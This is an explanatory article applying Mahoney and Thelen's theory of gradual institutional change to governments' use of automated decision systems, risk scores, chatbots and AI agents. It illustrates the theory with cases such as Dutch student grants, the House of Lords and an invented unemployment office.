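# Gradual institutional change and the use of AI in government

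## Institutions, officials and the kinds of AI that governments use

Gradual institutional change is the slow remaking of laws, agencies and other lasting arrangements without openly abolishing them. Political scientists began studying it because some of the largest changes in how states work are never decided by a single vote. In the 2000s they sorted it into four modes: layering, drift, conversion and displacement. Governments are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into tax offices, benefit agencies and ministries. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) reports that a European Commission monitoring project had counted 1,295 cases across Europe by 2024, with 40% already in operation. Such a system can change who settles a claim without any change to the wording of the statute behind it, which is the kind of situation the theory of gradual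 change deals with.

In this literature, an institution is a lasting set of formal or informal rules and procedures that structures behaviour and distributes power and resources. Parliaments and pension schemes are both institutions. Institutions rarely stay the same because they distribute power. Pension rules, for example, determine who may claim, who has to prove what, and who pays when the office makes a mistake. They leave some people better off than others, and the people who do badly have a lasting reason to press for a different interpretation. The formal rule is the text of the law or manual, and practice is what officials and systems do under that rule. Either can change while the other stays the same.

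The usual illustration comes from *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) by the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, who gave the typology its standard form. Their paper opens with the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. The Lords grew out of thirteenth-century consultations between the Crown and great landowners, and by the early nineteenth century it was a settled chamber of hereditary aristocrats. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it, and the party had good chances to do so in the decades after the Second World War but never did. Governments of different parties passed smaller reforms. The Liberals replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power of delay in 1911, Labour shortened the delay in 1949, and the Conservatives let the Crown appoint members for life, including women, in 1958.

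In 1999 a Labour government passed the House of Lords Act, which ended the membership of 667 hereditary peers, by Politics.co.uk's count in *House of Lords Act 1999*, but let up to 92 stay. Later, when one of the 92 left, a by-election brought in another hereditary peer. The exception lasted twenty-six years. The first section of the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* removes the clause that created it in a single line, and the last hereditary members lost their seats on 29 April 2026.

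Even that ending was partial, because ministers agreed to give some hereditary members life peerages after the opposition argued that it relied on the hereditary members' experience. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, 77 hereditary peers still sat on the last day, and two weeks later the government announced life peerages for 26 of them. Further reform is likely to come in the same small steps, according to New Law Journal.

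In *From aristocracy to 'assetocracy'*, Macartney (2026) doubts that the new rule moved much power. With a team at the University of Birmingham, Macartney found more than 260 peers who each hold several shareholdings worth over £100,000 each, and argues that a financial elite has replaced the aristocrats. This argument is suggestive but not settled, because shareholdings are better evidence of who sits in the chamber than of how they use their seats. Still, a change in the formal rule is weak evidence of a change in the practice of power, and vice versa.

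Scholars of institutions long paid little attention to sequences like this. On the older view, an institution stays stable until a shock, such as a war or an economic collapse, disrupts it, and then a new arrangement becomes stable in turn. Path dependence is the way early choices become harder to reverse as people and organisations build their plans around them. A critical juncture is a brief period when the usual constraints loosen and actors' choices have unusually lasting effects. Mahoney and Thelen accept that shocks matter, but they argue that the older view explains little about cases like the Lords, where no breakdown occurred and yet the chamber of 2026 shares little with that of 1910 beyond its name and some of its procedure. Their own account starts from the fact that someone has to interpret and enforce every rule, which allows change without anyone altering the text.

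### How discretion moved: one Dutch student grant

Discretion is the freedom an official or system designer has in interpreting and enforcing a rule. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" have so much of it that their daily decisions become the policy the public gets. Lipsky's officials dealt with applicants in person. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how computers affected that discretion in large agencies that decide thousands of individual cases under a legal framework.

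"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" describes three forms that an agency deciding individual cases can take. In a street-level bureaucracy, case managers meet applicants and make the decisions. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle individual files, but software does most of the assessing. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases without human involvement, and the key people are the system's designers. The administration of Dutch student grants went through all three forms in about forty years.

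Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials at the State Student Grants Department decided applications in the early 1960s. An official judged whether the applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and a superior signed the decision. If the applicant's father was a shopkeeper who kept no proper accounts, the official estimated his income. Officials might ring the dean to ask how a student was getting on, and might award a girl less than her brother because, they reasoned, she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

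The department brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each step that staff automated forced them to standardise the step before it. A template for decision letters needs fixed categories of decision, fixed categories need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs the same data from everyone. By the early 1980s an allocating officer was still formally responsible for each student's assessment, but only accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. In practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, officers "merely pressed a button". Parliament changed the formal rules in 1986, some twenty years after practice had begun to change, with a Student Finance Act that set out the assessment in elaborate detail. From then on clerks typed in the forms, software produced the decisions, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

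After a reorganisation around 1996, the clerks began to disappear as well. Applicants entered their own data, and the agency linked its system to others to get income data from the tax authorities and personal data from the municipalities. The remaining staff built and connected systems, managed production, or answered questions and complaints.

Nobody in that last office exercised discretion over a particular student, but designers still exercised it when they chose which definition of income to use, what a vague term in the statute meant, and how one process fed the next. When they turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, they chose a reading of the Act that an administrative court later rejected. A designer who misreads a clause harms everyone it covers at once, while a caseworker who makes the same mistake harms only the people on one caseload.

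The move still has considerable advantages. Details such as the student's car and the girl's sewing no longer affect decisions, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But they worried about control, because courts, supervisors and appeal procedures had developed around the official who decides a case, and it was unclear to whom system designers answered for how they had translated the law into software.

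Eighteen years later Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found that this pattern had advanced. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, the registration passes automatically to the child benefit agency, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer settled 77% of these claims. Civil servants handled the rest, because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because a foreign element left data missing. The result then triggered an automatic application at another agency for a means-tested supplement. Formal authority had not moved, since software engineers and data analysts still worked under the powers of ministers and senior managers. Yet even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in these old, much-patched systems. When an agency retracted a decision already stored as a code, staff could not delete the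 code and could only add a note that it was wrong.

How widely this account applies is debatable. Bovens and Zouridis confined it to mass decision-making and thought it most likely where the law has an if-then structure, which leaves out most teaching, nursing and policing. Some researchers also doubt that front-line officials lose so much of their discretion. Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, quote a Dutch study which concluded that computerisation "does not destroy operational discretion, but rather obscures discretion", and they find that officials are left with the exceptions that software cannot process. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation, and can widen an official's judgement in complex cases while narrowing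 it in routine ones. All of these positions hold that discretion survives automation, but they differ over how much stays with the official who handles the case.

Newer systems reduce officials' discretion and, unlike anything in the grant office, also influence how officials use the discretion they still have. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) makes this point most strongly about systems that communicate in ordinary language.

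### Four kinds of AI, by what the office hands over

"AI in government" covers very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five technical classes, based largely on whether anyone can inspect a system's logic and who built it. It also reports that 41% of the influential papers reviewed draw conclusions broader than the system under study can support. For the question of who holds discretion, it is enough to sort systems into four kinds by what the office hands over to them.

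*Fixed-rule automation* takes over the application of a rule, which programmers write as code and software runs on each case. Examples include the Dutch child benefit system and Dutch income tax. In the mid-2010s, the computer settled some 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns, and a set of fraud-risk rules picked out the rest for an official. People disagree about whether to call this AI. It is included here because Rystrøm and colleagues find widely cited papers that do, and because a simple rule can do a lot of harm. They give the example of a benefit rule that rejects anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

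With *risk scores*, the office relies on a model to estimate what a person is likely to do or suffer. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) explain in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance* that such technologies learn patterns from large quantities of data, whereas traditional software follows logical statements written by a programmer. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model trained on its past child welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Because the model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, auditors can see which facts push a score up, which they can't do with more complex models. In Denmark, tools for job-centre caseworkers predict who is at risk of long-term unemployment and suggest programmes. The caseworker still decides, but starts from a ranking based on other people's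 data.

A *language-model assistant* takes over reading, searching and drafting. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility. It cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). At the launch the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, 2026).

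Officials have such assistants too. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, found that a large share of the listed systems retrieve, summarise or draft. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers, where choosing those details used to be part of the officer's judgement.

Language models also fail differently from coded rules. They are probabilistic, and *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that a rule-bound administration can use them only so far as someone can check their output against statute and procedure. Without such a check, New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Vendors usually reassure governments that staff keep the decisions that matter. Google says this about the service that Missouri and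 the US health department are trying out, according to EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies*. The Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s also kept formal control of their decisions.

*Agentic AI* carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval at each step, so the office or the citizen delegates the task itself. South Korea's science ministry has commissioned three consortiums, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to give every citizen free agents that make reservations and payments through messaging apps, phone calls and texts. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reported in September that testing would begin in October. The science minister has since set 15 December 2026 for the launch of a government-led public service that includes a chatbot for taxation and other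 official business, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Estonia is rebuilding its state chatbot, Bürokratt, so that a language model can query public databases by itself, and hopes that it will eventually coordinate the AI agents of separate agencies.

These agents mostly act for the citizen, so they don't fit neatly into Bovens and Zouridis's account, which is about discretion inside the agency. They may affect officials through the claims citizens make. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that when claiming takes almost no effort, the number of claims may grow beyond what an agency can process. An assistant can also easily become an agent. America.gov will become one if it starts filing applications, and no benefit rule would have to change.

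Few scholars have applied the four modes of gradual change to any of these systems, so anyone classifying a risk score or a benefits chatbot has to work mostly from the definitions of the modes. Which mode fits the AI that governments use today? What signs could an agency's staff, auditors or claimants use to recognize such a change before its effects are obvious? How much of the change can a government undo once the caseworkers have left and other agencies have built on the results?

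## Four modes of gradual change and the conditions that favour each

Scholars developed the four modes in separate studies of legislatures, training systems and welfare states, and only later put them together. For layering, Mahoney and Thelen cite Eric Schickler's *Disjointed Pluralism* (2001), a study of the US Congress, and Thelen's earlier work. The term is older than either, and Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, traced it through sixty years of scholarship and concluded that the concept had changed gradually.

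The concept of conversion comes from Thelen. In a 2003 essay, which appeared in French as *Comment les institutions évoluent* (2013), she criticised models that separate too sharply what keeps an institution going from what changes it, and proposed layering and conversion as two ways institutions evolve by small steps. The German case in her 2004 book, *How Institutions Evolve*, shows why this separation is hard to maintain. German trade unions opposed the firm-based system of vocational training when it began in the late nineteenth century. As more of their members held credentials from that system, the unions came to want to control it more than to abolish it, and their support made it sturdier.

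The concept of drift owes most to the political scientist Jacob Hacker. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, questioned the common view that welfare states had hardly changed since the 1970s. Most American programmes had survived attempts to cut them, but Hacker argued that the protection they gave had become less complete. Part of the reasoning, as Farrell (2005) explains in *Layering and Drift*, is that opponents can stop a bill at so many points in American lawmaking that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult. Those same points make programmes hard to update. If a benefit stays at $200 a week while prices rise by 3% a year, after twenty years it buys what about $111 bought at the start, even though nobody has voted for a cut.

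In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen combined these ideas into a list of five modes, adding displacement and exhaustion. They were studying the slow liberalisation of rich economies, which they thought other scholars too often dismissed as a series of minor adjustments. They used "displacement" for cases where an arrangement already on the margins slowly became dominant. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a short summary of the book, gives the example of market liberalism, which was present in many economies before the 1980s but dominant only afterwards.

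### The mode that dropped out

Exhaustion is the least settled of the five modes. Dolata (2011), in *Radical Change as Gradual Transformation*, describes it as the gradual collapse of an institution that has outlived its purpose, whereas an institution in drift still exists formally but matters less. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, a study of the German welfare state and vocational training, instead describes an institution that undermines itself by overextending its resources. These mechanisms differ, since a scheme can become superfluous without overspending, and an early-retirement fund can run out of money because so many people want what it offers.

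Mahoney and Thelen left exhaustion out in 2010. Dolata points out that they gave no reason, and finds the whole list slightly arbitrary. Streeck had written in 2009 that time would tell which of the later modes would survive, and whether they were more than elaborations of Thelen's original two. Mahoney and Thelen may have omitted exhaustion because the scheme they adopted has no separate category for it. Until the institution collapses, the old rules are still there, their effect is changing and nobody has introduced new ones. On the four questions below, that makes the case either drift or conversion, depending on whether anyone is looking after the rules.

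### Four yes-or-no questions

Mahoney and Thelen's chapter opens *Explaining Institutional Change*, their edited book of case studies. In *A short history of studying incremental institutional change*, van der Heijden (2010) credits the book with clearer definitions than Thelen's earlier work and with trying to explain why change takes one form or another. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann report in *Studying Incremental Institutional Change* that critics still find the concepts unclear. But the definitions are easy to state, because each mode has its own answers to four questions about the old and new rules.

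| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone remove the old rules? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does someone neglect the old rules? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the effect or enactment of the old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does someone introduce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Mahoney and Thelen put the dashes in the table themselves, presumably because it makes little sense to ask how people treat a rule that no longer exists. Their definition of displacement is broader than the 2005 version and includes both revolutions, which remove the old rules all at once, and slow competition between two systems. Their example of slow competition is the growth of markets in China and Cuba, where the state-controlled arrangements erode as more people defect to the new ones. In such a case the "yes" in the top row describes how the process ends,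 since the old rules may formally remain in force for years while people abandon them.

The example of layering is a school system that adds vouchers, which let parents spend public money at a school of their choice. Neighbourhood schools and their local funding formally stay the same, but pupils and money may go elsewhere over time. The "no" in the third row seems to conflict with the same chapter's definition of layering as the attachment of new rules that change how the original ones structure behaviour. The two are consistent if the "no" means that officials go on applying the old rule as before. The neighbourhood school still admits and teaches pupils in the same way, but its role in the school system has changed.

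Drift requires a change in outside conditions and a failure to respond to it. In Japan, people moved to the cities but the boundaries of electoral districts did not change, so a rural vote came to count for more than an urban one. The governing Liberal Democratic Party benefited from this and held on to power partly by neglecting to reallocate seats. Mahoney and Thelen treat this inaction as a way of changing the institution, even though the rules about seats stayed the same.

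Conversion differs from drift only in that nobody neglects the old rules. Instead, someone uses them for a new purpose. The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) began with a mainly religious mission, and as society became more secular a new leadership turned it into a general community organisation. The outcomes of conversion and drift can look the same, so an observer has to know what the people in charge were doing to tell them apart.

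### Vetoes and discretion

To explain why a particular mode occurs in a given place, Mahoney and Thelen look at two features of the situation, which they lay out in a grid adapted from Hacker.

The political context determines the veto possibilities, meaning how easily defenders of the existing rules can block change. These are strong where one defender is very powerful or where a proposal has to pass many separate points of approval. Some defenders can block a new way of applying a rule as well as an amendment to it. Veto possibilities also vary between institutions. For example, an independent central bank may be able to stop a change in financial rules but have no influence over welfare.

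The other feature is discretion, which the chapter illustrates with unemployment benefit. The law may require claimants to be "actively seeking work", or may pay them only until they find "appropriate alternative employment", and an official has to decide how those phrases apply to a laid-off machinist. How much discretion the official has depends, among other things, on how complex the rules are, what behaviour they regulate and how much money they involve.

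| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement | Conversion |

Where vetoes are strong and discretion is low, people who want change cannot repeal a rule, because its defenders would stop them, or bend it, because the text is too exact. But defenders who can protect an old rule cannot always stop others from adding new ones. Social Democrats across Europe kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private pensions alongside. Conservatives hope the balance will shift towards the private schemes in the long run.

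High discretion combined with strong vetoes favours drift. A rule's defenders can block its repeal or an open change of purpose, but they cannot use a veto to make others provide the money, staff and amendments needed to keep it effective as circumstances change. Loose enforcement then makes the rule easy to neglect. Mahoney and Thelen mention the US agency for workplace safety, which has produced very different results under different presidents depending on how vigorously it enforced the same laws. The example does not fit drift neatly, because a president who deliberately appoints lax enforcers is doing more than neglecting a rule, and some readers would call that conversion.

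Displacement becomes likely when the defenders are weak and the text is exact. An exact text leaves little to reinterpret, so anyone who wants a different result has to change the text, and the defenders are too weak to prevent it.

The remaining combination, weak vetoes and high discretion, favours conversion. Nobody could stop challengers from repealing a rule and displacing it, but Mahoney and Thelen argue that they don't need to, because a vague rule already lets them get what they want with less effort. The rule's supporters may not object so long as nobody attacks the rule itself. In the US Constitution, for example, one line gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several states". Reformers based labour rights on it in the 1930s and civil rights law on it in the 1960s, and from the 1990s the Supreme Court read the same line narrowly to limit what Congress could do.

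All four predictions are about what is likely, and the chapter offers them as propositions for case studies to test.

### Who brings the change about

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, conditions affect the outcome through change agents, the actors whose conduct alters the institution. Mahoney and Thelen classify an agent by whether the agent wants to preserve the institution's rules and whether the agent follows them. Dividing actors into winners and losers would be too coarse, since the same person can win under one institution and lose under another. They also ask whose side each type of agent tends to take.

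| Change agent | Wants to preserve the rules? | Follows the rules? | Allies with the rules' supporters? | Allies with their challengers? | Usual mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subversive | No | Yes | No | No | Layering |
| Parasitic symbiont | Yes | No | Yes | No | Drift |
| Insurrectionary | No | No | No | Yes | Displacement |
| Opportunist | Either | Either | Either | Either | Conversion |

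Subversives want to get rid of an institution, but they work within its rules and hide the extent of their opposition. The political scientist Paul Pierson compared such people to "termites in the basement". In a later chapter of *Explaining Institutional Change*, Tulia Falleti shows that in Brazil, under military rule, advocates of a universal health service run by municipalities took posts in the existing system and built a decentralised one inside it. Their work became visible only when democracy returned.

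Symbionts live off an institution they did not create. Parasitic symbionts depend on it for their survival but weaken it by the way they use it. Ato Onoma's chapter in the same book describes confidence tricksters in Kenya who sold forged land documents. The fraud worked only because people trusted land documents, and each forgery reduced that trust. Politicians let it continue and protected people's property in exchange for their support. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit and usually make the institution stronger. The table differs slightly from the text: it lists symbionts as breaking the rules, whereas the text describes parasites as exploiting the letter of a rule while violating its purpose, which a person can do without breaking the rule.

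Insurrectionaries openly reject the rules and organise against them. They prefer to replace an institution quickly but accept slow change if they must. Opportunists have no settled view on whether an institution should survive. They usually help keep it in place, because using the existing rules is easier than fighting them, but they become agents of change when they can benefit from a vague rule. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen workers' representation in the workplace and thereby the unions. Employers used ambiguities in those laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining weakened.

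These are roles, so one person can be an insurrectionary about one rule and an opportunist about another. Change agents also don't have to intend the result, since conflicts sometimes produce changes that no party wanted.

### One unemployment office under four sets of conditions

To compare the predictions, suppose an unemployment office pays benefits to 40,000 people. When an officer suspects fraud, the office keeps paying while the officer investigates, so the state bears most of the cost of error. The ministry then buys a model, trained on past fraud cases, that scores every claim from 1 to 100. The four versions of this case use the same software but differ in who can block a change and how much discretion the law gives officials.

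In the version with strong vetoes and low discretion, the benefits act lays down each step. An officer must interview the claimant and obtain two pieces of written evidence before stopping a payment. A small party in the governing coalition would vote against any amendment, and the caseworkers' union would go to court over any shortcut. In Mahoney and Thelen's grid, these conditions favour layering. The ministry leaves the act alone and issues an extra regulation under which claimants who score above 70 must also send in three months of bank statements. The coalition party may dislike this but finds it hard to oppose, because all the act's protections remain.

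The addition still alters the old procedure. If 2,000 claims a month score above 70 and each set of statements takes half an hour to read, the office needs an extra 1,000 hours a month. If its officers have 5,000 hours for all checks, the reading takes a fifth of that time, and the interviews become shorter or start later. Claimants also have more work, since they have to collect the papers. The likely change agent is a subversive, perhaps a head of the fraud unit who considers the interviews a waste of time but holds every one of them while proposing new uses for the score.

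If the coalition party and the union remain but the detailed act is replaced with a loose one, which requires only that an officer "consider the claimant's circumstances" before stopping a payment, the expected mode is drift. The ministry passes the scores to officers as information and makes no rule about them, so the model is part of the conditions under which officers work. Then a recession doubles the number of claims, and the share that the model flags also doubles. With the same staff, the time for each flagged claim falls from forty minutes to ten. In ten minutes an officer can do little more than agree with the score, but each decision still complies with the act.

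The union can stop anyone from deleting the duty to consider, but restoring the duty's old force would take more officers or a new clause saying what proper consideration involves. The union's veto cannot secure either change, and the finance ministry may be able to veto both. The office's director could be a parasitic symbiont without ill will. The director needs the duty to stay in the law because courts are more likely to uphold a decision that an officer has considered. Each year the director relies on the duty more, while it protects claimants less.

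In the third version the detailed act is back, but the government has a large majority, the union is weak and claimants have no organisation of their own. The act does not allow a payment to be stopped because of a score, so a minister who wants to do this has to change the act, and can do so easily. Mahoney and Thelen would expect displacement. A new law abolishes the interview, stops payment automatically at any score above 90 and requires the claimant to prove entitlement. The claimant now bears the consequences of an error and has no income until somebody corrects it. The minister comes close to the definition of an "insurrectionary", having campaigned openly against the old rules and wanting them gone.

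Displacement could also happen slowly under the same conditions. The ministry might keep the interview as an option that takes six weeks and offer a scored decision within two days. Most people without wages would choose the scored decision. After a few years, hardly anyone would use the interview track, and the ministry could cite that as a reason to close it.

In the last version the act is loosely worded and its defenders are weak, so conversion is the likely mode. The ministry bought the model to find organised fraud. The finance director, who has orders to cut spending, notices that people with irregular work histories tend to score high, and tells officers to treat a high score as a sign that the claimant is not "actively seeking work". The model is now used to test effort, although neither the act nor the software has changed. The director is acting as an opportunist, who could probably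 get a stricter definition of job-seeking from parliament but uses the existing phrase to avoid a debate. The same reasoning could also help claimants, if a different director used the scores to find people who make honest mistakes on the form and rang them up to help.

The invented office is more uniform than real ones. A benefits act may be exact about stopping a payment but vague about choosing whom to investigate, so using the same model could be layering in one task and conversion in the other. The office is also smaller than the theory's original cases. In a blog post, *Gradual institutional change*, the philosopher Daniel Little notes that these are all large institutions, such as Brazilian health policy and the Suharto regime in Indonesia, and wonders whether the same dynamics appear inside a single body like the Michigan Department of Human Services. For an office of this kind, outside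 bodies such as a parliament, a court or a finance ministry hold many of the vetoes.

Conditions can also change after the model arrives. Dolata, who studied how new technology changed the drug and music industries, thinks it improbable that a long period of change will follow one mode throughout, and expects several modes to reinforce one another or compete. The office with the bank statements could move from one mode to another. If the union loses members and the small party leaves the coalition, no one will be left to defend the detailed act. By then the ministry will have several years of scores and staff used to working from them, and it can present the repeal of the interview requirement as tidying up.

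## How to tell the modes apart, and what critics dispute

The invented unemployment office was easy to classify because the example fixed its conditions in advance. Someone studying a real office has to reconstruct those conditions from statutes, budgets, manuals and interviews, and two careful researchers can name different modes for the same events. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argue that scholars had defined drift, conversion and layering without giving clear empirical signs for telling them apart. They propose observable indicators and check them against existing studies of political economy.

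### Four things to look for

The indicators are the initial ambiguity of the rules, the way existing structures shape the change, the resources of the change agents, and the outcome. They are less necessary for identifying displacement, because the removal of an old rule is easy to see. In the table, the ambiguity entries for drift and layering are Rocco and Thurston's expectations, and the other entries follow from the definitions of the modes.

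| Indicator | Drift | Conversion | Layering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ambiguity of the rules | Low | High | High |
| How existing structures shape the change | They stop or discourage an update | They let someone redirect the rules from inside | They protect the old rules but leave room for additions |
| Resources of the change agents | Enough to block an update, if anyone attempts one | Authority over how the rules apply, or influence with those who have it | Enough to add a rule but not to remove one |
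| Outcome | Same rules, different effect | Same rules, new purpose | Old rules working differently beside new ones |

Ambiguity is hard to measure because a successful reinterpretation makes a text seem vaguer than it did to its first readers. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act. The US Congress passed it in 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade", and corporations later persuaded federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too. Today the phrase looks open to either reading. To show that the rule was ambiguous from the start, a researcher needs evidence from around 1890, such as records of legislators arguing about whom the phrase covered.

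The best evidence for the second indicator is often a reform that did not happen. In the early 1990s, American reformers tried to extend health coverage as private insurance shrank, and a coalition of affected industries and conservatives defeated them. Hacker points out that someone studying changes in formal policy would count this defeat as a non-event. But it is central to identifying drift, because it shows that an update was available and opponents could stop it.

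The resources a change agent needs differ greatly between modes. People who want a rule to drift only have to block updates to it, whereas the corporations that converted the Sherman Act had to win in court. Researchers need separate evidence of outcomes, because the text of a rule shows little about what claimants receive. Hacker complained in 2004 that good data on changes in benefit rules were scarce, and data on how officials carried out the rules even scarcer.

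### Two histories as a test

Rocco and Thurston tried the indicators on Thelen's history of skills training in Germany and on Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's account of rising inequality in the United States. Some of the evidence stayed ambiguous, and the facts of the two cases help explain how this could happen.

In the German case, a law of 1897 let chambers of artisans certify skills. The imperial government wanted a strong class of independent craftsmen as a counterweight to the labour movement. The unions later accepted the system, and it ended up serving people it was meant to weaken, which suggests conversion. But large engineering firms had also pressed for their own certification alongside that of the artisans, which looks like layering. The classification therefore depends on whether a researcher asks whom the system served or who could issue a certificate. The ambiguity indicator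 doesn't settle the question, because the law specified who could certify skills but left open whose interests training would serve in the long run.

Hacker reports that the income of the top 1% of US households, after taxes and benefits, rose by 201% in real terms between 1979 and 2000. Hacker and Pierson blame much of this rise on politics, including the refusal to update old laws. Labour law is one of the clearest examples, and Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, treat it as a long drift that has never ended in a major revision.

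The interpretation of the same statute has also changed. Mahoney and Thelen note that union organising has gone very differently under different presidents, depending on whom they appoint to the National Labor Relations Board, which interprets the law. Galvin and Hacker limit drift to cases where neither the rules nor their interpretation change. By that definition, any effect the board's appointees had on unions by reinterpreting the law is conversion, so the weakening of American unions involves both drift and conversion. Measuring how much each contributed would require estimating what would have happened under an updated law, and Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that such claims are contestable.

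Published histories are also a fairly easy test of the indicators. Thelen, Hacker and Pierson had already chosen the facts that mattered to their arguments, so the indicators only had to match expert judgement on well-documented cases. Applying them to a ministry whose history nobody has written yet would be harder.

### Are ambiguity and discretion the same thing?

The leading accounts contradict one another on which conditions favour each mode. Rocco and Thurston expect drift where rules are clear and layering where they are ambiguous. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where discretion is high and layering where it is low. If ambiguity and discretion were the same thing, at least one of these accounts would be wrong about both modes.

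Hacker's 2004 article contains an earlier version of the grid that Mahoney and Thelen adapted, with nearly the same two dimensions. For every mode, the two grids match on one dimension and differ on the other.

| Mode | Discretion in Hacker | Discretion in Mahoney and Thelen | Barriers to formal change in Hacker | Veto possibilities in Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Low | High | High | Strong |
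| Layering | Low | Low | Low | Strong |
| Conversion | High | High | High | Weak |
| Displacement ("revision" in Hacker) | High | Low | Low | Weak |

Hacker disagrees with Mahoney and Thelen about vetoes because they have different ideas of what a veto can stop. For Hacker, vetoes are obstacles to passing legislation. He argues that high barriers favour conversion, because reformers who cannot pass a bill turn to bending the existing policy. Layering needs low barriers, because adding a programme takes a new law. Mahoney and Thelen also let defenders of the existing rules veto new ways of applying them, which makes conversion difficult where defenders are strong. They think defenders are much worse at stopping additions. If a government office needs only a contract to buy a risk score, Hacker's legislative barriers hardly apply, and layering could occur even where parliament is deadlocked.

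Both sides of the disagreement over drift have a good argument. Hacker argues that a policy drifts when it leaves too little discretion for officials to stretch the rules to meet new circumstances or for opponents to bend them to their own ends. Mahoney and Thelen argue that drift requires a gap between a rule and its enforcement, and that loose enforcement makes room for one.

Distinguishing ambiguity from discretion resolves much of the conflict. A text is ambiguous if reasonable readers can disagree about what it requires. Discretion is the freedom a person has in practice, and it depends on supervision, money and courts as much as on wording. A speed limit of 50 is clear, yet the police choose which streets to watch and whom to stop. Conversely, the duty in the invented office to "consider the claimant's circumstances" is vague, but the officer would have no discretion over it if software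 applied one fixed reading to every file. The text would still be ambiguous, but the system's designer would have chosen the interpretation for everyone.

Mahoney and Thelen use a single category, discretion in "interpretation/enforcement", because they hold that ambiguity is permanent and that even formal rules never cover every situation. But this hides two different forms of drift. In one, the text is precise but out of date, like the US minimum wage, which falls in value as prices rise. In the other, the text may be fine but nobody enforces it properly, as with the forged land documents in Kenya. Rocco and Thurston's clear rules fit the first form, and Mahoney and Thelen's high discretion fits the second. Yet Mahoney and Thelen's own example of Japan's electoral districts belongs with the first, because the boundaries were exact and officials had no say in which district a voter lived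 in.

Even drift through neglected enforcement does not always require discretion. Galvin and Hacker count it as drift when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with a growing population. Such an inspectorate may have no freedom over how it treats a case and simply reach fewer of them. They list three conditions for drift: political polarisation, numerous and binding veto points, and weak provisions for automatic updating. Hacker and colleagues similarly make drift depend on how sensitive a rule's effects are to their context, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Neither list includes discretion, although Thelen co-wrote both the 2015 chapter and the 2010 one. On balance, the evidence favours dropping high discretion as a general condition of drift and keeping it for cases of neglected enforcement.

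The distinction helps less with layering. Public pensions fit Mahoney and Thelen's account, and Hacker's. Pension formulas are so detailed that, in Hacker's words, they "virtually run themselves", which is part of why conservatives added private accounts alongside public pensions. Brazil's health reform fits Rocco and Thurston's account better, because the activists who built a municipal health system inside the military regime's relied on gaps in the existing arrangements. Perhaps both routes are common, since opponents have a reason to add something alongside a precise rule and can more easily argue that an addition is allowed when the rule is vague.

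### Overlapping labels

The argument about discretion is one instance of a broader criticism of the theory. Van der Heijden and Kuhlmann examined the peer-reviewed empirical studies that applied the theory between 2005 and 2015. They found considerable quantitative support for three common criticisms: its concepts lack clarity, its picture of agency is too static, and it has little analytical power. They also found that scholars who tried to repair the theory tended to stretch its concepts or invent new ones, which weakened it further.

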